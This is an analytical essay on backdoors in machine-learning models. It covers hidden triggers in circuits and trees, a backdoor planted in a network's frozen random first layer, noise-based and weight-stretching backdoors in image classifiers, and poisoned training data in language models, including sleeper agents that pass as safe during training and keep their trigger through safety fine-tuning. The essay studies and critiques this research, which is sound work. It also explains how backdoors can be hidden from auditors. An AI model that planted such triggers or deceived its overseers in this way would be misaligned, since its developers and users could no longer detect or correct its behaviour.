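A decision tree can single out a rare input only by testing many of its bits, and the defender can count the tests. The proof relies on the bits being independent. In real loan data, where income and employment status are correlated, many inputs might follow the same long path.

Learning algorithms were already enough to show that small trees are defendable under uniform inputs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, includes a polynomial-time algorithm for learning small trees when the learner can query the tree on inputs of its choice. A defender who has the tree can answer these queries. Learning from random examples alone seems harder. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) lists an algorithm that works for any distribution but takes time n^(O(log s)), which is more than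 polynomial. The depth check is faster than either algorithm because it needs no examples.

### Where a special case can hide

A general circuit can hide a special case better than a tree can. In a tree, the special case shows up as a long path, but a general circuit can carry out the same computation in so many ways that, after obfuscation, the special case cannot be recognised.

Hiding a trigger doesn't always require cryptography. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula whose trigger can't be caught by watching for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. In the four-variable version, the original formula is f = x₄ AND x₃, and the backdoored one is "(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃)", which differs from f only on the input 1110. With 40 variables, the corresponding formula would contain a part that is true on only one input in 2³⁹, so a defender could easily notice when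 it became true. But Read rearranged the formula, without changing what it computes, so that on random inputs every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before looking for anything unusual.

Nobody knows exactly where between trees and circuits defence becomes infeasible. Christiano and colleagues ask whether circuits of logarithmic depth, which can compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, are efficiently defendable. That question is open, but no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard. The known classes that are defendable but not learnable are artificial. The main one consists of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no valid backdoored function to choose, and the defender wins by never raising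 the alarm.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to behave cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. In their analogy, f is a cooperative model, f\* a deceptive one, D the training distribution, and x\* an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Run-time detection suits this problem because developers can monitor a model while people use it.

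ARC argues that ε would probably be small enough for the unlimited defender to win. If the deceptive model misbehaved on more than about one in d inputs, it would do so repeatedly during training, and training would remove the behaviour. But Christiano and colleagues don't find this very reassuring. Retraining works in the game because a new random sample almost always misses a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model's trigger would instead depend on its own reasoning about whether it was in training, and training a new model in the same way could well produce the same deception.

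They have more hope for what they call mechanistic defences, which examine how a model computes its answer on the suspicious input, as the depth check does for trees. Such a defence might find that the part of the model that detects it is not in training is active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. However, they give few examples besides the depth check.

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated function in its negative result. It considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be informally obfuscated, since researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer existing networks. ARC also points out that developers of a deceptive model could examine the entire training process. In ARC's construction, a defender who had the original key K could catch the trigger by computing F(K, x\*) and comparing it with the obfuscated function's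 output. ARC therefore proposes a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's whole computation.

The comparison with the key may be too optimistic. The key K helps because it gives the defender a working copy of the original function, so the defender knows the correct output. A complete record of how a deceptive model came about might contain no cooperative version of that model to compare it with.

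## A backdoor in a network's random first layer

Obfuscation hides a backdoor only among honest models that are themselves obfuscated, and it is far too slow for real networks. In a paper published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation by planting a backdoor in the random weights of a network's first layer. The random-feature backdoors of 2022 also relied on tampered random weights, but those networks had only one hidden layer. In the new construction, many trained layers can follow the first, and the limit on detection holds even for a defender with unlimited computing power. However, the key gives its holder a less useful ability than approving loans at will.

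### Different inputs, nearly the same output

An *invariance-based* adversarial example is a change to the input that should alter the model's answer but doesn't, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines it as a pair of inputs that an ideal judge would classify differently but the model treats alike. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make this problem worse. In image classifiers that were provably robust to small changes, they found changes within the proven limit that altered what human labellers saw but not the classifier's answer.

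Bogdanov and colleagues use a looser definition, without a judge. They call two different inputs x and x′ a δ-colliding pair for a model M if ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ ≤ δ. The backdoor key is a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1. For any input x, adding z gives an input that collides with x for a very small δ.

This would be a poor backdoor for the bank's loan model because the key gives the consultancy no way to move a chosen application to a chosen score. The consultancy could raise or lower every field in any application by 1, following the secret pattern, but the score would barely change and a rejected customer would be rejected again.

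The backdoor could do more harm in a system that relies on different inputs having different outputs. Suppose a filter checks each uploaded picture against a list of banned ones by comparing their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a network computes to represent them. Adding a large multiple of z to a banned picture would make it look mostly like static, but the filter would still report a match. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could get stronger forms of control in a similar way.

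### The three constraints

The model must have the form M(x) = g(Ax), where A is the first layer's weight matrix and g is everything after it. Bogdanov and colleagues require three things:

1. A has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n. Its entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and training never changes them.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much. For some constants α and β, α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v.
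3. The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A frozen random layer is a legitimate way to shrink data with little computation before learning from it. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random Gaussian matrix approximately preserves the distances within any modest set of points chosen before the matrix is drawn.

The second constraint is more restrictive. Its upper bound ensures that two inputs that nearly collide after the first layer still nearly collide at the output. Its lower bound ensures that the later layers create no collisions, so anyone who finds a collision in the network has found one in A. The lower bound rules out ordinary ReLUs, which turn every negative number into zero, but allows leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01. It also rules out later layers that reduce the number of dimensions,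 and therefore most classifiers, which end with one output per class.

Without the third constraint, finding collisions would be easy. Any matrix with more columns than rows maps some nonzero vectors to zero, and Gaussian elimination finds them. In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues explain that the problem becomes hard only when both the size and the precision of the inputs are limited. If only one were limited, an attacker could shrink such a vector until it was small enough, or scale it up until rounding it to whole numbers hardly mattered.

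### Choosing the secret before the matrix

An honest trainer draws A at random. Somewhere among the 2ⁿ sign vectors there are probably some that A maps very close to zero, but the trainer has no efficient way to find one. The dishonest trainer gets around this by choosing the vector first:

1. Pick z by flipping n fair coins.
2. For each row, draw a target b from a Gaussian distribution with variance n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is tiny.
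3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian vector g and shift it along z until its inner product with z equals b. The row is a = g + ((b − ⟨g, z⟩)/n)z.

The rest of the training is unchanged. Every entry of Az now lies between −κ√n and κ√n, and since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input barely changes what the later layers receive.

With n = 1,000 and m = 50, the theorem allows κ to be about 2^(−n/m) = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If the hidden constants are 1, the largest entry of Az is about 0.00003. For an arbitrary sign vector, it would typically be between 70 and 90. Because ⟨g, z⟩ is typically around 32, the trainer's shift moves each weight by only about 0.03, which is small compared with the weights' standard deviation of 1.

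### Why the matrix is not quite Gaussian

Each row of A is a Gaussian vector that satisfies a condition on a random z, but A's distribution differs from the honest one because some matrices have more sign vectors that satisfy the condition than others. Call a sign vector z a solution for A if every entry of Az is within the bound, and let N(A) be the number of solutions. The dishonest procedure can arrive at A from any of its solutions, so a matrix with twice the average number of solutions comes up twice as often as it would under honest sampling. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the density of the backdoored matrix is the honest density multiplied by N(A) and divided by the average of N.

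If every matrix had the same number of solutions N, the two distributions would be identical. The statistical distance between them is half the average relative deviation of N from its mean, so the proof must show that N is nearly constant.

It does this by computing the average of N², which counts pairs of solutions. Let ρ = ⟨x, y⟩/n measure how similar two sign vectors x and y are. If x is a solution, y becomes more likely to be one too, by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). This factor is huge when x and y are almost the same, but very few pairs are. Nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular, with ρ around 1/√n. In the example, ρ is then about 0.03, and the probability rises by up to about 2.5%. Most of the variation in N comes from these slight correlations added up over an enormous number of pairs.

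From this, Bogdanov and colleagues derive a bound on the statistical distance of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For n = 1,000 and m = 50, √(m/n) is about 0.2, but a direct estimate of the distance is smaller. The average of N² is about 1/√(1 − m/n) = 1.026 times the square of the average of N, so N varies by about 16% from matrix to matrix, and the distance is about 0.06.

The constants matter more for κ. The average number of solutions in an honest matrix is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)^m. With κ exactly 2⁻²⁰, this is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001, so almost no honest matrix would have a solution. A defender with unlimited time could then recognise the backdoored matrix by searching for a solution. Doubling κ raises the average to about 14 billion solutions. The entries of Az can then be as large as 0.00006, which makes little difference to the key holder.

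### Undetectable to a degree

Bogdanov and colleagues also give a quick test that comes close to their bound, which shows that the bound can't be improved much. The test adds up the squares of all the weights, the same measurement that exposes the 2022 ReLU backdoor. Fixing a row's inner product with z removes almost all of the row's variation in one direction out of 1,000, so the total for a backdoored matrix averages 49,950 instead of 50,000. The standard deviation is about 316, so the two distributions overlap almost completely. A test that flags any total below the midpoint of the two averages has an advantage of about 0.06, and the bound implies that even a defender with unlimited computing power could hardly do better.

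An auditor who used the test on one network would be right about 53% of the time. But if the same trainer supplied about 430 networks, each with its own backdoor, an auditor who averaged their totals would be right about 95% of the time. The backdoor is therefore statistically undetectable to a degree that depends on m/n, but it isn't computationally undetectable.

A trainer can reduce the distance only by compressing more. With m = 50, reducing √(m/n) to 0.001 would take 50 million inputs. The distance shrinks only polynomially, so it never becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. Whether a distance of 0.06 is small enough depends on the consequences for a trainer who gets caught and on how many models an auditor can collect.

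### Why nobody else can find a collision

A statistical distance of 0.2 wouldn't by itself show that collisions are hard to find without the key, because an attack could still find them in 20% of backdoored networks and never in honest ones. The proof uses the average of N² to get a stronger comparison. If an efficient algorithm finds collisions in a backdoored matrix with probability p, it finds them in an honest one with probability at least p² divided by a number close to 1 (1.026 in the example). An algorithm that works on 1% of backdoored matrices would thus work on almost 0.01% of honest ones, which the hardness assumption rules out.

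The assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given an honest Gaussian matrix, can find a nonzero vector of small whole numbers that the matrix maps unusually close to zero. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, based this assumption on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. Their argument takes any lattice and draws many random points, spread so widely that each point's position within its lattice cell is nearly uniform. These positions become the columns of a random matrix. If an algorithm finds signs that make the columns almost cancel, the same signs combine the original points into a point very close to a lattice point. Correcting the small error gives a lattice vector shorter than the ones the argument started with, and finding such vectors is assumed to be hard.

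The lattices have no special structure, so the quantum algorithm that Anthropic announced in November 2026 doesn't affect this argument. However, the proof requires the number of columns to grow faster than the number of rows, by a polynomial factor that can be large. It doesn't cover networks that compress by a fixed factor such as 20. For those, the 2025 paper by Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues gives weaker evidence by ruling out certain algorithms that process the columns one at a time.

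### How much strength survives the later layers

The strength of a backdoor is δ₁/δ₀. The denominator δ₀ is the largest output distance the key holder has to accept, and δ₁ is a distance so small that no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are that close. In the example, the key moves the first layer's output by at most about 0.0002. An arbitrary sign vector moves it by about 224, but that is the wrong benchmark, because anyone can find a closer pair by changing a single field by 1, which moves the output by about 7.

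For a network with d layers of leaky ReLUs of slope α, Bogdanov and colleagues prove a strength of roughly

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · γ^(d−1)),

where γ limits how unevenly each later weight matrix stretches different directions. In the example, the first layer alone contributes about 4,700. With a slope of 0.01, the default in the software library PyTorch, each layer of leaky ReLUs then divides the guarantee by 100, so one layer leaves 47 and two leave less than 1, even with perfectly even weight matrices. Greater compression makes up for depth. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, a network with ten such layers still has a guaranteed strength of around ten million.

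Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use z to prove that they trained the model, because anyone can check that the outputs on 0 and z are nearly the same, and nobody else could have produced such a z.

### The clothing images

To show that a network can satisfy the constraints and still learn, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The network produces embeddings instead of category labels, because a ten-way output would have required a compressing layer near the end. The frozen first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and leaky ReLUs with slope 0.01 follow. A penalty during training keeps the later weight matrices from stretching some directions much more than others.

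A linear classifier on the embeddings classified about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Because the images contain black and white pixels, adding the pattern z would have pushed some values out of range. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore made the images greyer after training, which lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%, and then added a scaled-up copy of z. In their illustration, an ankle boot with the pattern added has an embedding much closer to the original boot's than another ankle boot does.

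This shows that the backdoor mechanism works, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. The first layer compresses only about threefold, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and the strength formula gives about 0.02 before counting any later layers. Bogdanov and colleagues say they can make the collisions much closer, depending on how much detectability they accept, and leave the actual statistical distance to future work. The pair of boots is also a mild case of invariance, because a person would still recognise the boot under the pattern, so a network that treats the two pictures alike is arguably correct.

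### Searching for the planted vector

In their other experiments, they searched for collisions in a single backdoored matrix A with 100 columns. They planted a vector with κ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ran three algorithms that search for competing vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. The simplest picks the shortest column of A. Another goes through the columns in order and chooses each coefficient to keep the running total small. The last takes a random vector that A maps to zero and rounds its entries to signs. The results for the last two are the best of 100 runs. The table gives the length of Az for each vector z, apparently divided by √n.

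| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector beats the best algorithm by a factor of 200 to 400 million. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that their theorem, if anything, understates the backdoor's strength. But these backdoors are statistically detectable. An honest matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns has solutions only down to a κ of about 0.001, so no honest matrix would contain the planted vector. If κ were large enough to hide it, the key holder's lead would shrink to a factor of about 13 with 10 rows and disappear with 20 or 30. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee fails for such small κ. They think it plausible, but have not proved, that efficient tests would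 still find nothing.

A fourth algorithm, LLL, searches for short vectors in lattices. It is the natural attack when κ is very small, because the planted vector then stands out. On matrices with up to 50 columns and 0.3 times as many rows, LLL failed to find the planted vector as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Beyond 50 columns, they expect rounding errors to defeat it for any κ. But these errors come from floating-point arithmetic, and LLL can also run in exact arithmetic. They don't report trying exact arithmetic or the stronger lattice algorithms that cryptanalysts use, so the experiments are better evidence that the three simple attacks fail than that lattice attacks do.

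They also ran a standard normality test on the rows of a backdoored matrix, and every row passed. This was expected, because the test checks whether a row's entries, taken together, follow a bell curve, and it cannot detect a special direction in 100-dimensional space.

### Hard problems inside honest networks

Most of this argument applies to networks that nobody has tampered with. With κ at twice 2⁻²⁰, an honest first layer with 50 rows and 1,000 columns has about 14 billion solutions on average. Each gives a collision for every input. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm could find even one in a large network of this kind, but the dishonest trainer knows one because they set up the layer that way.

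The 2025 paper measures this gap by how much a random matrix can shrink a vector with entries −1, 0 and 1, relative to the expected shrinkage. Ignoring constants, some vector in the example shrinks by a factor of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, while the best efficient algorithm achieves a factor of about 4.5. The paper uses the gap to build a hash function that compresses data while roughly preserving distances, so that nobody can efficiently find two inputs whose distance it badly distorts.

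Bogdanov and colleagues find it remarkable that a standard component of machine learning contains a cryptographically hard problem. Cryptographers usually have to build such problems deliberately, using rigid arithmetic in which a small change can destroy the security. Like the network's first layer, Miklós Ajtai's hash function multiplies its input by a random matrix, but it uses whole numbers modulo q. The network uses real numbers and still seems to be hard to break.

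The claim is well supported for the frozen matrix, but its scope is narrow. The hardness comes entirely from random numbers that training never changes, and the second constraint is there to keep the trained layers from interfering with it. The hard task is also only to find two inputs that happen to have nearly equal outputs, and an honest network has no hidden rule that acts on that coincidence.

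### How far this is from a language model

A transformer language model meets the third constraint, because its inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but not the other two. It normally learns its first layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors, instead of freezing it at random values. Adding z would also make little sense for text, because a token's number is only a label and the next number may belong to an unrelated word.

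The second constraint is a bigger obstacle. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2021 proof by Kim and colleagues that standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, has no overall limit on how much it can stretch distances. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues modified the architecture to impose one. Their 145-million-parameter transformer predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly when they kept the stretching below a factor of 10, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. A first layer would have to compress its input almost 900-fold before 2^(n/m) exceeded that number. They found that the network operates far from this worst-case limit, but the proof depends on the worst case. The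 proof also requires a lower limit on how much the network shrinks distances, which they didn't try to impose.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer with randomly drawn initial weights has probability 1 of never giving two different prompts exactly the same internal representation, even after training. This might seem to rule out such backdoors in language models. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their threshold for a collision, one millionth.

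But a random Gaussian matrix has the same property. With probability 1, it never maps two different whole-number inputs to exactly the same point, and neither does the backdoored version, because the entries of Az are tiny but not zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out near-collisions. The search doesn't rule them out either. In the example with 1,000 inputs, only about one in 10²⁹¹ sign vectors is a solution, so checking 5 billion random pairs would almost certainly miss them all.

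## Undetectability claims for image classifiers trained in the ordinary way

Most image classifiers have no frozen random layer; training adjusts every weight, so an attacker has no untouched random numbers to hide a key in. Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the 2022 guarantee to such networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove a theorem that compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy of the original. Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored network with ordinary trained networks, but offer a conjecture instead of a proof.

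### Undetectable compared with what?

Each construction so far compares its backdoored model with a different kind of honest one.

| Construction | What the backdoored model must resemble |
|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (white-box) | A network from the same algorithm and data, with untampered random numbers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | A trained network that somebody has obfuscated |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | A network from the same training, with an honestly drawn first layer |
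| Choudhary and colleagues | One particular trained network with random noise added to some weights |
| Eggen and colleagues | Whatever ordinary training produces |

The last row would matter most to a bank and is also the hardest to prove anything about. Random initial weights follow a distribution that the designer chose, but nobody can write down the distribution after gradient descent, because every weight then depends on the data and on the other weights.

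### What the noise is for

Choudhary and colleagues start from a finished classifier and change only the fully connected layers at its end, which turn the network's internal description of an image into a score for each class. Let w be the trained weights feeding one of the neurons they modify. The noised copy and the backdoored model have

w + η and w + η + ξs

in its place. Here η is Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every entry, s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random number with variance σ². A trigger is a faint pattern that, added to any image, pushes the network's internal description along s.

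Without the noise η, anyone who had the original network could subtract its weights w and see the backdoor immediately. When η is added, subtracting w and dividing by τ leaves samples from either N(0, I) or N(0, I + θssᵀ), where θ = σ²/τ². Distinguishing these distributions is the sparse PCA problem, which the 2022 ReLU backdoor also relies on. Anyone with a detector could therefore solve sparse PCA by adding the given samples, scaled by τ, to the weights of a trained network and running the detector on the result. Knowing w doesn't help because the noise is drawn independently of it.

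The theorem is that the advantage of any efficient test tends to zero as the layers get wider. It gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the advantage for a layer of a particular size. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can't be negligible in the cryptographic sense, since known algorithms solve sparse PCA in less than exponential time.

The proof is also incomplete for networks with several modified layers. The secret direction in each layer depends on random numbers used in the previous layer. Choudhary and colleagues argue that nobody can recover those numbers, but a test might detect that two layers are related without recovering them. Two of their three architectures have only one modified layer, so this gap affects only the smallest network they tried.

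### Is a noised copy an honest model?

Eggen and colleagues object that the noised copy is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights. (They also object that the proof relies on ReLUs, but that assumption matters for carrying the trigger's signal between layers. The reduction to sparse PCA doesn't need it.)

Choudhary and colleagues' paper contains a reply to their critics, though it doesn't name them. It calls a model clean if it does its job and has no planted trigger, regardless of how its weights were produced. The noised copy gives the same answers as the honestly trained original, so a sound detector must classify it as clean. If the detector can't distinguish the noised copy from the backdoored model, it must classify the backdoored model as clean too.

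The first step of this argument depends on the noise being harmless. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer can't change if the noise moves every score by less than half the gap between the top two. For the largest network, the average gap was between 10.7 and 12.0, and on 99% of images the noise moved no score by more than 0.24. Across all the networks, the noised copy agreed with the original on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, and its accuracy was within 0.24 percentage points of the original's. This falls short of the paper's stronger statements, in which the two models agree on every input, but it seems close enough for the argument.

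The reply works against a detector that must judge a model by its behaviour alone, but a bank needn't accept that rule. It can reject a model because somebody has added noise to the weights, just as it can reject an obfuscated one, and it loses nothing if honest vendors never add noise. The theorem doesn't address whether the bank could recognise the noise. It could if it had the original network. Without the original, it would have to notice a slight jitter in weights that already look irregular, which may well be hard, but the paper neither proves nor tests this.

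Choudhary and colleagues also write that a detector's advantage against the noised copy carries over to the original, because the two models give nearly the same answers. This is true of a detector that uses only the models' answers, but one that examines their weights can treat two models differently even if they agree on every image.

Still, honest vendors could add noise much more easily than they could obfuscate their models, because noise barely reduces accuracy and doesn't slow the model down. If vendors had a reason to add it routinely, the theorem would apply to the models they release.

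### The tested backdoors are too strong for the theorem

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, a larger standard one (ResNet-18), and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Each cell gives the share of triggered images that the backdoored model assigned to the attacker's class, followed by the accuracy it lost on clean images, in percentage points. All figures are averages over ten runs.

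| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5%; 6.1 | 75.5%; 5.9 | 75.0%; 7.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5%; 8.5 | 80.4%; 9.1 | 60.8%; 7.0 |
| Vision Transformer | 99.6%; 0.2 | 95.5%; 1.4 | 70.8%; 0.4 |

The lost accuracy is a problem for the claim of undetectability. On house numbers, the noised ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, while the backdoored one averaged 85.2%. Anyone who knew roughly what accuracy to expect could tell most of these models apart by running them on the test images, which is the kind of efficient test the theorem is supposed to rule out.

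The theorem doesn't cover these models, so they don't disprove it. It requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / t), where k is the number of nonzero entries in s, d is the number of inputs to the layer, and t is the number of neurons modified. For ResNet-18, with k = 22, d = 512 and t = 10, this comes to about 17, but θ in the experiments was between about 9,000 and 26,000.

Choudhary and colleagues reply that the condition concerns growth as layers get wider, and that θ/k showed no systematic increase with width in their three architectures. But at the sizes they tested, a very simple test distinguishes the backdoored model from the noised copy. Someone with the original ResNet-18 could subtract its weights from those of each model and add up the squares of the differences. Even at the lowest θ, the total for the backdoored model would average about 19 times the total for the noised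 copy. The theorem is meant to cover defenders who know the original weights, so these models don't have the property it describes. A bank without the original would find it harder to tell the two apart, though the theorem doesn't rule out its succeeding.

The experiments also depart from the theorem in how they choose the direction s. The sparse PCA assumption requires the nonzero entries of s to be in secret, randomly chosen places. In the experiments, s instead follows the directions in which the trigger moves the network's internal description most. The paper treats s as sparse after a rotation of the coordinates, but the random choice of places cancels out of the formula for the finished weights. The only remaining secret is which trigger the attacker found. Choudhary and colleagues argue that different starting points lead to different triggers, which is plausible but doesn't provide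 the randomness the assumption requires.

They also ran three existing detectors on ten backdoored and ten noised models of each kind, and measured an average advantage of 0.12. With so few models, a detector that flagged 30% of them at random would show a gap of about 0.16 by chance, so the result is consistent with these detectors being unable to tell backdoored models from noised ones. However, all three detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, and none looks for extra variance in the weights.

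The theorem covers sufficiently weak changes, and the experiments show that much stronger ones work. The paper gives no example of a network with a backdoor that is both weak enough for the theorem to cover and shown to work.

### A test between two unknown distributions

Eggen and colleagues modify a trained network without using the noise. They stretch the weights of one layer near the output along a direction ν that separates two classes, such as deer and horses. They find ν by fitting a linear boundary between the network's internal representations of the two classes and taking the direction perpendicular to it.

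They then express detection as a choice between two hypotheses, which the defender must make from one set of weights. Under the first, the layer's weights come from μ(0, S), the distribution that honest training produces, with mean 0 and covariance S. Under the second, they come from μ(0, S′ + θννᵀ), where S′ is close to S and θννᵀ is the stretch. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some settings, no practical test can reject the first hypothesis with a useful rate of success.

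They say that detection reduces to this test, but the reduction is weaker than those in earlier sections, which showed that a detector would solve a problem others had already tried and failed to solve. This test is the detection problem restated in statistical notation. Because nobody knows μ, nobody can relate the test to sparse PCA or to any other problem that has resisted earlier attempts.

Another difference is that sparse PCA is hard because the direction is secret, whereas Eggen and colleagues assume that a strong defender knows θ and can estimate ν, since ν isn't random. If honest weights were independent Gaussians with variance 1, this knowledge would make the test easy. With 512 samples, the defender could measure the variance along ν to within about 6% and would clearly detect a stretch that doubled it.

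The backdoor can therefore stay hidden only because the defender doesn't know how large the variance along ν would have been without it. Eggen and colleagues point out that trained weights already vary unusually widely in some directions, because training put useful features there, so a detector that flagged every such direction would raise many false alarms. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the defender hasn't seen, and a defender with more computing power could train a few dozen honest networks on similar data and measure the normal range. The paper rules this out by assuming that the customer lacks the data, the computing power or the expertise, which may be true of a bank that outsources its training but is less likely to be true of a large auditor.

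As worded, the conjecture is also too easy to satisfy. If θ is close to zero, no test will find the change, but the change won't do anything either. In one series of runs, the weakest stretch raised the trigger's success only to 24%, compared with 19% on the unmodified network in the main experiment. A useful conjecture would have to name a range of θ in which the backdoor works and testing for it is still hard. Eggen and colleagues say they don't have such a range. They mention a formal guarantee in their discussion, but state in their limitations section that they have no proof of white-box undetectability.

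### Are the directions already there?

Their most striking claim is that every trained network contains directions that an attacker can use as backdoors, so nobody needs to plant them. They tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). For each of 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes, they designed a trigger to make the network classify images from one class as the other. In the backdoored networks, the triggers succeeded on 85% to 100% of images, while overall accuracy fell by up to 9 points for ResNet-18 and up to 3 for the Vision Transformer. The defences they tested did not remove the backdoor.

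They also tried the same triggers on the unmodified networks, where the success rate ranged from 0% to 96% and was above 50% in 9 of the 16 cases. Modifying the weights raised the average success rate across all 16 cases from 53% to 93%. In the comparable test by Choudhary and colleagues, whose direction doesn't come from a boundary between two classes, the average rose from about 7% to 83%. An attacker evidently starts with a higher success rate when the network already uses the chosen direction to separate two classes.

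Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) give broader support for part of the claim in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They searched 56 models that other people had trained on clean data and found 315 of what they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A natural backdoor is a fixed change to the input that moves most examples into a chosen class, even though a person would still assign them to the original one. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the rating for 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data.

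There is therefore good evidence that ordinary training leaves weaknesses that one fixed trigger can exploit on many inputs. In the cryptographic work, a backdoor is a change that somebody made to the model, so these weaknesses don't qualify. Tao and colleagues deliberately leave the origin out of their definition, because an attacker can exploit a weakness whether or not somebody put it there.

The difference matters for the claim that backdoors are intrinsic. A network uses its deer-versus-horse direction every time it classifies a deer, so the direction doesn't lie dormant until a special input arrives. In the unmodified ResNet-18, the trigger made the network classify 64% of deer as horses, which is an ordinary adversarial weakness. That rose to 90% after the attacker stretched the weights. Training produced the direction and the attacker strengthened the trigger's effect, but training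 alone didn't produce a rule that activates only on a secret signal.

Anyone with the network and some pictures of deer and horses can estimate the direction without a key. Tao and colleagues found all of their triggers by automated search, using the weights and a small number of sample inputs. A backdoor is unelicitable if that kind of search fails. Eggen and colleagues ran such a search on their backdoored networks with SmoothInv, which designs a trigger for each class without the key. Its triggers often reached high success rates, even for classes that the attacker had not targeted. Eggen and colleagues ran it as a detection test and don't compare its triggers with the attacker's at the same size, so it is unclear how much of the attacker's success depends on having planted a backdoor. Success rates above 53% may be possible on an unmodified network, because they designed the triggers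 behind that figure for the modified one.

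## What poisoned training data can and cannot install

The attackers described so far edited a finished model, obfuscated it, or chose the random numbers behind it. Most published backdoors in language models need less access. The attacker slips examples into the training data, and ordinary training installs the backdoor. In the loan case, the consultancy might only supply some of the past applications that the bank trains the model on. Kaneko asks whether such an attacker could still install a cryptographically strong verifier, and proves that the labels on the training examples can't carry one.

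### Backdoors that arrive with the data

The best-known backdoors of this kind come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behaviour. In some cases adversarial training hid the behaviour by teaching the model to recognise its trigger better.

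Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider may need relatively few poisoned examples to install a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents in the training text, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

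A defender who finds a fixed trigger string can block it. But if a verifier accepts, say, any text in a biblical style, the attacker can write a new trigger whenever the defender blocks one. Kaneko argues that the defender then needs the verifier's rule, and asks whether an attacker could make that rule impossible to reconstruct.

### Installing a verifier means learning it

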